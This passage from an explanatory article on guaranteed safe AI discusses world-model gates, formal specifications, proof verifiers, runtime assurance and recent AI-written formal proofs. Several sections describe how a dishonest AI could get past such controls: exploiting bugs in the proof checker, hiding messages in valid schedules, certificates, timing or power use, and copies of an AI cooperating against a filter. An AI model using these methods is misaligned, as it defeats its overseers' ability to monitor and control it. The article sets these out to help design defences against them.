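The gate improved safety adherence for all four agents in the computer work, though two of them completed clearly fewer tasks. In the household it helped only Gemini. Optional advice helped less, and Qwen and GLM adhered to the safety rules slightly less when they had it. Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when the predictor was available. The gate's effect on token use is much clearer. With the gate, the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language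 model processes) per task in the computer work, and about 3.2 times as many in the household.

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs, with predictions up to six actions ahead for computer tasks and three for household tasks. Several missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy is a poor guide here because most actions are harmless. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five.

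In another experiment, the researchers altered the predictions that Qwen's gate relied on in the computer work. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, safety adherence rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. The gate still had the predictor's original verdicts, so this shows only that the explanations were not what made the agent safer. When the researchers also reversed the verdicts, adherence reached 90.1, the highest score, but completion fell to 13.7. A gate that blocks harmless actions stops nearly all the work, and an agent that gets little done breaks few rules, so a guardrail's safety score means little without its completion score.

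Finally, they replaced the predictor with a system that tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Adherence was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, and agents still broke rules later in the run. An accurate forecast of the next step does not show whether the task can still be finished afterward without breaking a rule. To check that, a verifier has to consider the whole course of action, and its world model has to stay reliable for that long.

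## Stating what counts as safe

Even a perfect world model only predicts the effects of a system's outputs. People still have to define unacceptable outcomes precisely enough for a verifier to check for them. They can find mistakes in a world model by experiment, but they have no instrument for detecting that a rule leaves out something they care about.

### A limit instead of a score

A safety specification is a condition that a system can meet completely. Developers often use a reward function instead, which gives each outcome a score for the AI to make as high as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on a condition that can be fully met because a system that has met it gains nothing by pushing further, as with the fixed limit on lead at the waterworks. They therefore rule out scores that can rise forever. A score can have an upper limit and still rise forever. Suppose a hospital with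 $n$ backup generators scores $1 - 1/n$. Each new generator raises the score, but it always stays below 1, so an AI that maximises it always has a reason to add another. If the hospital only requires a score of at least 0.99, the hundredth generator meets the requirement and the next one adds nothing.

Specifications can also include conditions that reward functions typically cannot express. Some refer to what would have happened otherwise, such as "no patient is worse off than if the AI had done nothing". Others, which computer scientists call hyperproperties, compare several possible runs of a system. For example, a power company might promise that its controller does not favour the streets where shareholders live, meaning that the controller would make the same decisions if the shareholders lived elsewhere. Nobody can check this from a single run.

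Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes stating separately what a system should achieve and which states it must avoid. Once a system meets its specification, the specification no longer pushes it to optimize further, but other demands still can. If the owners also ask for the cheapest way to achieve the goal, the search for savings can push the system to the edge of what the specification permits.

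### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. Level 0 has no specification. At Level 1, a pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety. At Level 2, developers write the rules in ordinary language and a black-box AI interprets them. A grid operator might write "keep the lights on and don't damage anything", but the result would depend on how the AI interprets "damage". Ammann similarly criticises Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, because it is not entirely clear how the principles translate into behaviour.

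From Level 3 upwards, the specification is at least partly formal. At Level 3, people write limited rules that are fairly easy to express, such as "a robot must not collide with anything". Control engineers do this routinely. At Level 4, the main rule is in formal logic, but a neural network supplies the meaning of some terms. For example, a car might have to stay a metre away from anything a network classifies as a pedestrian. At Level 5, an AI assembles the specification from smaller parts, and people audit each part. At Level 6, people again write the specification by hand, but it covers comprehensive properties, such as a general definition of harm, that take great effort to formalise. A Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

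The higher levels cover more, but they leave more room for error. A network that recognises pedestrians well in ordinary traffic may still miss some, and a planner searching for the fastest permitted route would then favour the streets where it misses them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Learning the rules from people's behaviour has a different problem, because several sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Somebody who always takes the stairs may like exercise or be afraid of lifts, and watching them climb more stairs won't show which.

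It often helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision mathematically, even though nobody can define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian.

### A specification for a power grid

Suppose an AI decides every second how much each power station produces and which switches are open. One danger is that a line carries more current than it can bear and fails, which shifts its load to other lines. The operator therefore requires that, from any normal starting state, the probability of overloading a line within 24 hours is at most one in a million. Let $B$ be the set of states in which some line is overloaded, $s_t$ the state of the grid after $t$ seconds, $\pi$ the controller and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of world models that the evidence leaves open. The specification is

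$$P_M(s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le 86{,}400 \mid \pi) \le 10^{-6} \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A limit of one in a million per day allows a risk of about one in 2,700 per year, and the people accountable for the grid have to decide whether that is acceptable.

The controller could meet this specification by disconnecting every customer, since a line that carries no current cannot be overloaded. The specification alone doesn't favor this, because normal operation would also meet it. But if the operator also asks for the lowest fuel bill, disconnecting every customer becomes the cheapest way to meet the specification.

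The repair is to forbid blackouts too. Let $C$ be the set of states in which some district has been without power for more than ten minutes in total that day. Counting the total stops the controller from cutting a district off for nine minutes at a time, over and over. Storms will sometimes cause long outages whatever the controller does, so with a limit of one in a million the gate might reject every controller. The operator could allow one in a thousand:

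$$P_M(s_t \in C \text{ for some } t \le 86{,}400 \mid \pi) \le 10^{-3} \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A cheap plan could still drain every battery and reservoir by midnight, causing the grid to fail minutes later. The operator therefore also has to limit the probability of ending the day in a state from which a simple backup controller could not keep the grid safe. Ammann points out that this kind of recoverability can be easier to verify than a complete notion of safety. Even with this limit, the controller could cut power to the same poor district for nine minutes every day, so the operator will probably need to add more rules.

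Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification only shift the problem without solving it. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, asking what worries them and why it would or wouldn't happen. Engineers would also come up with the grid's forbidden states this way. Writing those states down formally lets a machine check every plan against the whole list and lets outsiders read the list and object to it. Ammann also expects narrow AI systems, much like davidad's elicitors, to help find gaps such as the blackout.

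### Boundaries as a minimal standard

An AI that acts on much more than one grid could need an endless list of forbidden states. Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a short, understandable list could prevent an existential catastrophe, and he hopes to base that list on boundaries. Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) uses this word for whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. People with very different values might agree on where a boundary lies, because it is not just a matter of opinion. Critch thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold.

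Critch gives a mathematical definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). It divides the world into the inside of the living system $V$, the environment $E$, and a boundary with two parts. The passive part $P$ carries influence inward, as the senses do, and the active part $A$ carries it outward, as speech and movement do. *Infiltration* is influence that reaches the inside or the active part without going through $P$. At each step it equals

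$$I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big),$$

which is the number of bits that the environment adds to a prediction of what the person will think and do next, for somebody who already knows the person's present state and perceptions. Suppose a coin lands in the next room. If a woman hears the result and decides to go out because of it, the infiltration is zero. If a hidden implant makes her go out whenever the coin lands heads, and stay in otherwise, it is one bit. *Exfiltration* is the matching quantity for influence that leaves the inside without going through $A$. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, connects the two to everyday values in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022): keeping information in protects privacy, and keeping outside control out protects free will.

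A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, each by its own decision-making process. Surgery on a consenting patient seems to be a similar case.

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects davidad's statements about using boundaries as a minimum standard for the first very powerful AI systems. In 2022 he imagined a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees its citizens basic security and does nothing else. For citizen $i$, let $b_i$ be zero if nobody violates their boundaries and negative otherwise, and let $r_i$ be zero if they have a baseline of natural resources and negative if they fall short. The watchman's score is

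$$U = \min_i \, \min(b_i, r_i).$$

The score cannot rise above zero, so the watchman can in principle satisfy it fully, and no benefit to one citizen can make up for a violation against another. The drawback of taking the minimum is that once one citizen has suffered a violation of −10, the score stays at −10 even if a million others suffer violations of −9. The essay supports using boundaries but not giving an AI the task of minimising violations. An AI with that task has to police everyone, whereas a rule that the AI must not violate boundaries itself requires no such power.

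The mathematics is also at an early stage. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) describes a workshop where a small group listed the key words and symbols from a talk and concluded that even the symbols were still intuition, because the group had not agreed on what kind of mathematical object each one stood for. Garrabrant doubts that every boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part, since both sides, or neither, may control some of it. A boundary around fixed regions of space no longer encloses a grasshopper once it jumps, although a more general definition might let the boundary move with it. One reader asked at what age a child, who begins inside its mother, has full boundaries.

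### Persuasion, displacement and omission

Violence is the easiest case for this standard, since an attack damages the body and may end the person's ability to decide. Persuasion is much harder, because a manipulative message arrives through the eyes or ears. These belong to the passive boundary, so the message's infiltration is zero, the same as a weather forecast's. Critch's definition also includes the system's continued functioning as a decision-maker, which might cover a message that drives somebody to suicide but would not obviously cover one that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings. The number of bits also doesn't measure harm, since a single bit that switches off a pacemaker can kill, while an implant could let in thousands of harmless ones.

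AI-run companies could slowly displace people economically without crossing any boundary, by outbidding them for land, jobs and energy through voluntary sales. Davidad's resource baseline would prevent the worst outcome, but somebody has to decide how high to set it, and people could keep their baseline while losing all influence over their society. Critch also counts groups and states as living systems with boundaries, so gradually shifting a state's decisions from its people to machines might violate the state's boundary. The definition does not specify when such a shift is an attack and when it is ordinary political change.

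The standard mostly doesn't cover harm by omission. Davidad accepts that the standard could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. This limit may be reasonable when the goal is to prevent extinction. But the standard is a poor one for systems that people depend on, because a grid controller can kill hospital patients by doing nothing. Boundaries could therefore serve as a minimum for every system, with additional rules for each task.

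### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two kinds of specification for machines that make DNA to order. The ambitious one requires an AI to verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The modest one requires only that the machine provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will prove such machines safe, because a sequence can do harm in many ways and a proof would require a full specification of what counts as harm. A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a much stronger claim than the one proposed. The paper Dickson criticizes contains both claims, so the criticism is fair only to the stronger one.

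Ammann's answer is to test sequences for cell entry, as with Dickson's virus, instead of for harm. Let $H(x)$ mean that sequence $x$ is harmful and $T(x)$ that it fails the test. Refusing every sequence that fails is safe only if

$$H(x) \Rightarrow T(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof about the machine assumes this condition, which is a claim about biology. Ammann would eventually have the machine refuse only sequences that nobody can prepare a defence against, so that it refuses fewer useful ones. Safety would then also depend on having the defences ready in time.

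Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, described a much simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board keeps a list $L$ of permitted sequences, and the machine makes $x$ only if $x \in L$. Because the rule isn't defined in terms of harm, the proof only has to show that the machine obeys the list and that nobody can tamper with it. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the proof is still valid and the machine will make it. A list of permitted sequences is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new and dangerous sequence will be on neither, and only the permitted list would block it. However, a researcher with a new and harmless sequence has to wait for approval.

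Dickson seems right that nobody can currently prove that a machine's products will never hurt anyone. Omohundro's rule offers the weaker assurance that the machine makes only what the board has approved. That would still be valuable if a hostile AI took control of the laboratory's computers, since, according to Omohundro, today's machines let anybody synthesise anything.

### Manipulation and open-ended conversation

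A board could not approve every sentence a chatbot might produce, and the same sentence can help one reader and mislead another. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would instead require a reliable way to read a black-box model's beliefs. Dickson finds the same difficulty with misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

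A definition of manipulation would also have to separate it from legitimate ways of changing somebody's mind. Bayes' theorem at least describes how evidence should change beliefs, but there is no comparable rule for preferences. Changing preferences can be legitimate too, since a good teacher changes what students want as well as what they know.

The approach is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and one critic asked Ammann how anyone would write a specification against that. If the answer is not to build such systems, the critic wanted advocates to say so plainly. Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but thought that a thousand hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. Nobody knows a safe number, and a limit low enough to be reassuring would also rule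 out most conversation.

Ammann concedes that open-ended conversation lies outside the approach. If a system can manipulate people, the remaining option is to limit it to outputs that a specification can cover, such as a schedule for the power stations. The people working with it have to keep to this limit too, because an operator who asks the AI to explain its schedule, or to help draft the next version of the specification, is reading free text again.

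## The verifier and the gate

A world model and a specification together define which outputs are acceptable. The verifier must establish whether a particular output is acceptable, and the gate acts on the result. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people don't need a second AI as capable as the first to check its plans. If they did, they would have to trust that second AI instead.

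### Finding a proof and checking it

Take the simple checker that knows only that squares are never negative and that the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. It rejected some harmless expressions because it could not rearrange them. An untrusted AI can do the rearranging. To show that $2x^2 - 6x + 5$ is never negative, the AI submits

$$2x^2 - 6x + 5 = (x-1)^2 + (x-2)^2.$$

The checker multiplies out the brackets, confirms that the two sides match and applies its two rules. For an expression with hundreds of variables, the AI might search for hours, but the checker would still only multiply and compare. If the AI submits the wrong squares, by mistake or on purpose, the two sides differ and the checker rejects the submission. Nobody needs to know how the AI found the squares or why it offered them.

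The squares are a proof certificate. In his 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI, davidad wanted certificates that could be checked by a program simple enough for people to understand and verify by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a program. The idea is about fifty years old. Lawrence Paulson's history *50 years of proof assistants* describes Edinburgh LCF, a program in which only a small kernel could create theorems. Users could add search procedures of any complexity without having to trust them.

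Designers can also restrict the AI that searches for proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it do nothing except send proofs to a checker and add the accepted ones to a library. It would know little about the outside world and have no direct way to act on it.

### Bugs in the checker

A small checker can still be wrong, and an AI that searches for anything the checker will accept may find the mistake. Several such mistakes came to light in 2026 in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The mistake let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers fixed it on 22 July. It did not affect comparator, the tool they recommend for checking possibly dishonest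 proofs.

Six days later they fixed a bug that did defeat comparator. It had let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, pass the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that the same files also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda had a different bug, and according to Lean's notes, a single proof could exploit both. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. According to Lean's September release notes, adversarial testing with AI found three soundness bugs in the kernel, possibly including the two from July.

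A second checker therefore helps less than it would if errors occurred at random, since an AI can search for a proof that exploits flaws in both. The illustrative risk budget allowed 0.01% for the verifier, which also looks optimistic given these bugs. Lean's kernel supports a rich logic, and the Collatz bug was in one of its more intricate features, so a much smaller checker should have fewer places for such bugs. AI can also help find them before anyone relies on the checker.

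A correct checker can still approve the wrong statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file in which Lean accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines addition as multiplication, so the proof is valid, but Lean's tools still display the statement with a plus sign. A gate should therefore keep its own copy of the definitions and the statement to be proved, and take only the proof from the AI.

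### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. The other levels fall into three groups, shown here with the kind of claim each could support about a reservoir.

| Levels | What the verifier does | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5: testing | Runs improvised, standard or randomised tests. From Level 4, a tool adapts its inputs to make the system fail, and at Level 5 it also looks at the system's internal states | "The reservoir did not overflow in any of 10,000 tests." |
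| 6–7: convergence in the limit | Searches in a way that would eventually cover every case. At Level 7 it begins where trouble seems likeliest | "Our current estimate is a 1% chance of overflow, and it would become correct if the search ran long enough." |
| 8–10: sound bounds | Establishes a limit on the chance of failure in a finite time | "The chance of overflow is at most 1%." |

Suppose the reservoir can face a million combinations of weather and valve settings, all equally likely. A Level 6 search checks combinations in no set order and will eventually reach them all, but nobody can tell how many it has missed so far. At Level 8, the verifier also measures how many it has covered. If it has found 990,000 different combinations safe, at most 10,000 can be dangerous, so the chance of an overflow is at most 1%. At Level 9, a proof could show that the remaining combinations are safe without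 checking each one, reducing the bound to zero. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

All these figures are relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, whereas davidad's thesis also accepted Level 7. The difference matters at a gate because an estimate that would eventually be right may be far too low when the gate uses it. Level 10 adds less, since people who trust the checker don't have to read the proof.

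### One proposal at the gate

Suppose the waterworks AI proposes a new pumping schedule for tomorrow and submits it with a certificate. The operators had already fixed the world model, the specification and the exact statement to be proved, which is that the chance of unsafe water under this schedule is at most one in a million. The checker confirms that each step of the certificate follows from earlier ones and that the last line is the required statement. The gate then sends the schedule to the pumps.

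The gate refuses if a step is invalid, if the last line is a different statement, if the checker runs out of time, or if the AI never answers. The pumps then follow a more cautious schedule that passed the same check in advance.

Davidad planned for AI systems to receive counterexamples or error messages and keep revising until their proofs passed. Allowing retries makes the gate much more useful, because few first attempts at a long proof succeed. It also gives a dishonest AI more chances to find a bug in the checker, so operators have reason to limit the attempts and examine the failures.

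### Messages hidden in correct answers

A pump schedule can be safe for the water and still contain a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules pass verification and differ only in the minute each pump starts, the AI can choose one of them to send 10 bits to an accomplice who numbers them the same way. Ammann's remedy, a proof that only one schedule is acceptable, reduces the message to one bit.

When many schedules are acceptable, designers can add a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one that uses the least electricity and, if several are equal, the first in alphabetical order. The certificate then also has to show that no acceptable schedule ranks higher, which is usually much harder than showing that this one is acceptable.

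Paul Christiano suggested another method in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). The designers add random conditions until only one solution is left. If each condition excludes about half of the remaining schedules, ten conditions reduce 1,024 schedules to about one, and the AI cannot choose which one remains. That schedule could still be harmful if the specification has a gap. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

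The certificate needs the same care, since a statement usually has many valid proofs and a long proof has plenty of room for a hidden message. The gate can delete the certificate after the check and release only the schedule. Level 10 has a drawback here, because people read what the AI wrote and could receive such a message.

Christiano's filter also prevents signals sent through response times, because it accepts answers only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. It does not prevent signals sent through the computer's electricity use.

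Repeated use weakens the one-bit limit. Over 1,000 requests, an AI that sometimes declines can send up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. A series of yes-or-no answers can also let the AI choose the result. Christiano wanted to extract a proof without letting the AI choose it, by asking whether there was a proof of a certain length, then whether there was one that began with 0, and so on. The AI has to show the filter a valid proof to get a "yes", but it can get a "no" by withholding one. If the 1,024 schedules had ten-digit binary labels, the AI could steer this process to any of them by withholding schedules at the right moments.

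Christiano tried to prevent this by putting each question to a new AI and destroying any that failed to produce a proof. Commenters replied that the AIs might predict one another's behaviour and cooperate, some accepting destruction so that the final proof carried a message. He later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Designers who use the one-bit argument therefore have to count the bits across every answer from an AI and its copies, and limit the total.

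### A simple controller behind an advanced one

A pumping schedule ends after a day, but an AI that drives a vehicle or runs a power station acts continuously. Dickson objected that guarantees would at best cover short periods. Ammann's reply relies on the simple backup controller that the gate also falls back on. Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor decides when the backup takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

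Suppose an AI drives a train at 20 metres per second towards the end of the track, 500 metres away. The brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$, which is 200 metres at its present speed. The AI proposes to keep this speed for ten seconds. That would leave 300 metres, enough to stop, so the monitor allows it. The AI then proposes another ten seconds, which would leave only 100 metres. The monitor blocks this and applies the brakes, and the train stops with 100 metres to spare. Each check covers only ten seconds of driving and one use of the brakes, but the train can never run off the track, however long the AI drives it.

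In the traditional design, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking the backup's plans during operation. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command. The backup controller proposes a sequence that begins with that command and then brings the system to safety, for example by parking a car at the roadside. A decision module accepts the sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, which means that, under every disturbance the model allows, the system stays within its limits during the sequence and would still do so if it then repeated the last command forever.

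If the module accepts the sequence, it carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it rejects the sequence, it carries out the next stored command from the last sequence it accepted. The system therefore always has a safe plan in reserve. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe forever, whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a permanently safe plan and the module is correct.

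A module that refused everything would also satisfy this theorem, so another theorem covers usefulness. The advanced controller stays in charge at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a way back to safety, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every sequence that is permanently safe.

They tested the design in simulation, with controllers that were sometimes wrong. Twelve robots had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The decision module refused ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets while staying at least 1.724 units apart. In another test, neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart had to manage three F-16s, and two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. With the module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, and the required distance was 1,500. With four aircraft, the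 networks kept them safely apart without the module, but forced much larger detours than the module did.

For machines that have a safe state to return to, this answers Dickson's objection about short periods. According to Ammann, the check on the advanced controller may need to look only about two steps ahead. But a hospital's electricity supply has no safe state, and no backup controller can recall an email the AI has already sent. The model also has to be right at every step, so its errors still accumulate as the system runs.

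### Programs that no checker can decide

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents, which write and run programs in general-purpose languages. No checker that always finishes can correctly decide, for every such program, whether its effects comply with a policy, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything.

Every sound checker that always finishes rejects some harmless program. For any such checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and opens a floodgate if the checker approves it. The checker must reject this program, because approving it would make it dangerous. But once rejected, the program does nothing, so it is harmless.

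A gate can work despite this limitation because it does not have to decide every case. It can refuse any proposal that lacks a valid proof, whether the proposal is dangerous or just hard to prove safe. Nobody needs the floodgate program, and to get its work accepted, an AI can write programs that are easy to check, for example by avoiding loops that might run forever. McCann agrees that restricting a language can make such questions decidable, though it also limits what the language can express.

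A sound gate also refuses good actions that the AI can't prove safe. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 repairs to a power grid, of which 990 are safe, and it can prove 700 safe in the time available. The gate stops all ten dangerous repairs, but also 290 safe ones. If some of those 290 would have prevented a blackout, refusing them does harm, and operators will be tempted to loosen the rules. The size of this loss depends on the domain and on how good AI becomes at finding proofs. Undecidability doesn't determine it.

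McCann's own solution lets programs compute freely but not act. To send an email or change a database, a program has to submit a structured request to a gate, which checks whether it has permission. This question is always decidable, and in McCann's measurements the checks added no noticeable delay. But permission to set a chlorine dose does not make every dose safe. McCann accepts that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". A permission check can ensure that every action reaches the gate, but judging the consequences still takes a world model and a specification.

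### Networks too large to verify

If the verifier can check a neural network's outputs, guaranteed safe AI does not require verifying the network itself. This addresses a related objection, that nobody can verify the network inside a leading AI model, which is far larger than any network current methods can handle. For the pumping schedule, the checker examines the schedule and the certificate but not the network that produced them, just as it multiplied out the brackets without any information about where the squares came from.

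This reply works best when the output is a finished object, such as a schedule, a design or an ordinary program. It is weaker when the output is another neural network that will run a power grid by itself. Ammann's 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI acknowledges that a direct proof that such a network keeps the grid stable may be out of reach. The thesis favours certificates that an AI can learn. For example, an AI could look for a function $B$ that gives every state of the grid a number, with three properties:

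- $B$ is zero or less in every starting state.
- $B$ is above zero in every forbidden state.
- $B$ never rises from one step to the next while the controller is running.

If all three properties hold, the grid can never reach a forbidden state. Finding $B$ by hand may be hopeless, but an AI can train a second network to compute it. The checker must then confirm the properties for every state. This is easier than finding $B$, but it is still a large calculation because it involves the controller as well as $B$.

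Developers can also replace the network with an ordinary program that does the same job and is easier to verify, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Or they can keep the network and check each of its actions as it runs, with a backup controller ready to take over. Davidad recommended this where proving every case in advance would take an exponential amount of computation. Mehmood and colleagues' check took about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots under small random disturbances. A national grid has far more parts, and the backup has to take over whenever the check can't finish before a decision is needed.

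## What has been built and verified so far

The gates for waterworks and power grids described so far are still designs. People have built mostly verified software, along with some much simpler gates for AI agents. Software came first because a processor follows published rules that engineers chose, which makes a program's surroundings far easier to model than a reservoir and the people who drink from it.

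### From one kernel to a helicopter

Before AI could write proofs, the best-known success in software verification was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 seL4's developers published a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. A gate needs to run on something like this, because a program that can overwrite the gate's memory can bypass its check.

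Verifying the kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of finished kernel per person-year. Very few organisations would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such software on real machines in a programme called HACMS. Teams of attackers made sustained attempts to break into systems running seL4 and other verified components. Ammann reports that the components held up, even on a manned helicopter. This is better evidence than a proof alone, since attackers can exploit flaws in hardware as well as in code. But it applies only to the verified components, and the effort of writing proofs grew so quickly with a system's size that engineers could not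 simply verify the rest.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

AI has since made proofs much less work to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because the proof checker rejects anything the model makes up. Nine months later, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a community project of mathematicians had been working to formalise since 2024. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

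Pure mathematics needs no world model, and software needs only a small one of the machine that runs it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are ready-made pieces of code that many other programs include, so a flaw in one can affect every program that uses it.

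The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks whether it crashes. It can test only a sample of possible inputs, since there are about 1.1 trillion that are five bytes long. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each existing fuzz test into a statement to prove. For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program had to exit normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the space reserved for it. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the small programs through which a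 fuzzer passes inputs to a library.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage over human experts, though the gap is still several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how many of those lines a human expert would have needed, and "never crashes" is a much weaker property than "does what the specification requires".

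Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version.

The guarantee has other limits. The model describes a program that runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in, under a simplified description of Linux. It leaves out multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. A library that calculates the wrong answer without crashing still meets the guarantee. Claude found no proof for some of the entry points it tried.

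For guaranteed safe AI, the project's most interesting feature is the source of its specifications. Programmers had already written usable conditions into their tests for 123 libraries, so nobody had to work out what "safe" meant for them. People who want to specify safe drinking water or a fair power cut have no such set of existing conditions to use.

A side experiment in the same project involved a harder specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard version of Python. The proof could not establish that the description was right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Confidence in the description therefore still depended on testing, even though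 it described a computer program, which can be run as often as needed.

### What people still have to trust

Other groups soon published similar work. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The verified program was a small one built for the purpose, which handles one-to-one sessions and messages. It does not include all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on an x86 processor. The x86 instruction set is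 harder to model than RISC-V, but it is used in far more machines.

All these projects verified compiled programs instead of source code, so people no longer have to trust the compiler. This helps because compilers have many bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the change but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. People don't have to review the proofs, but they still have to review the specification and the descriptions of the processor and Linux, and a mistake in any of these can undermine the whole result. Even seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, had bugs after years of expert scrutiny.

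Keles also thinks AI has removed a safeguard that people hardly noticed. When a proof took years, readers could assume that its authors had chosen a property worth proving, because their reputations depended on it. Now an AI can prove something trivial about a program overnight, and the program's owner can call it "formally verified". Keles wants people to stop using that phrase and state exactly which properties they verified, and of what. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of such software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than experts could review in the old way.

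Tolmach and Klaus, who sell verification, also say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. They describe an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise one of the company's own software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but they don't think such a run can establish that the code is correct.

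### Enforcing rules on AI agents

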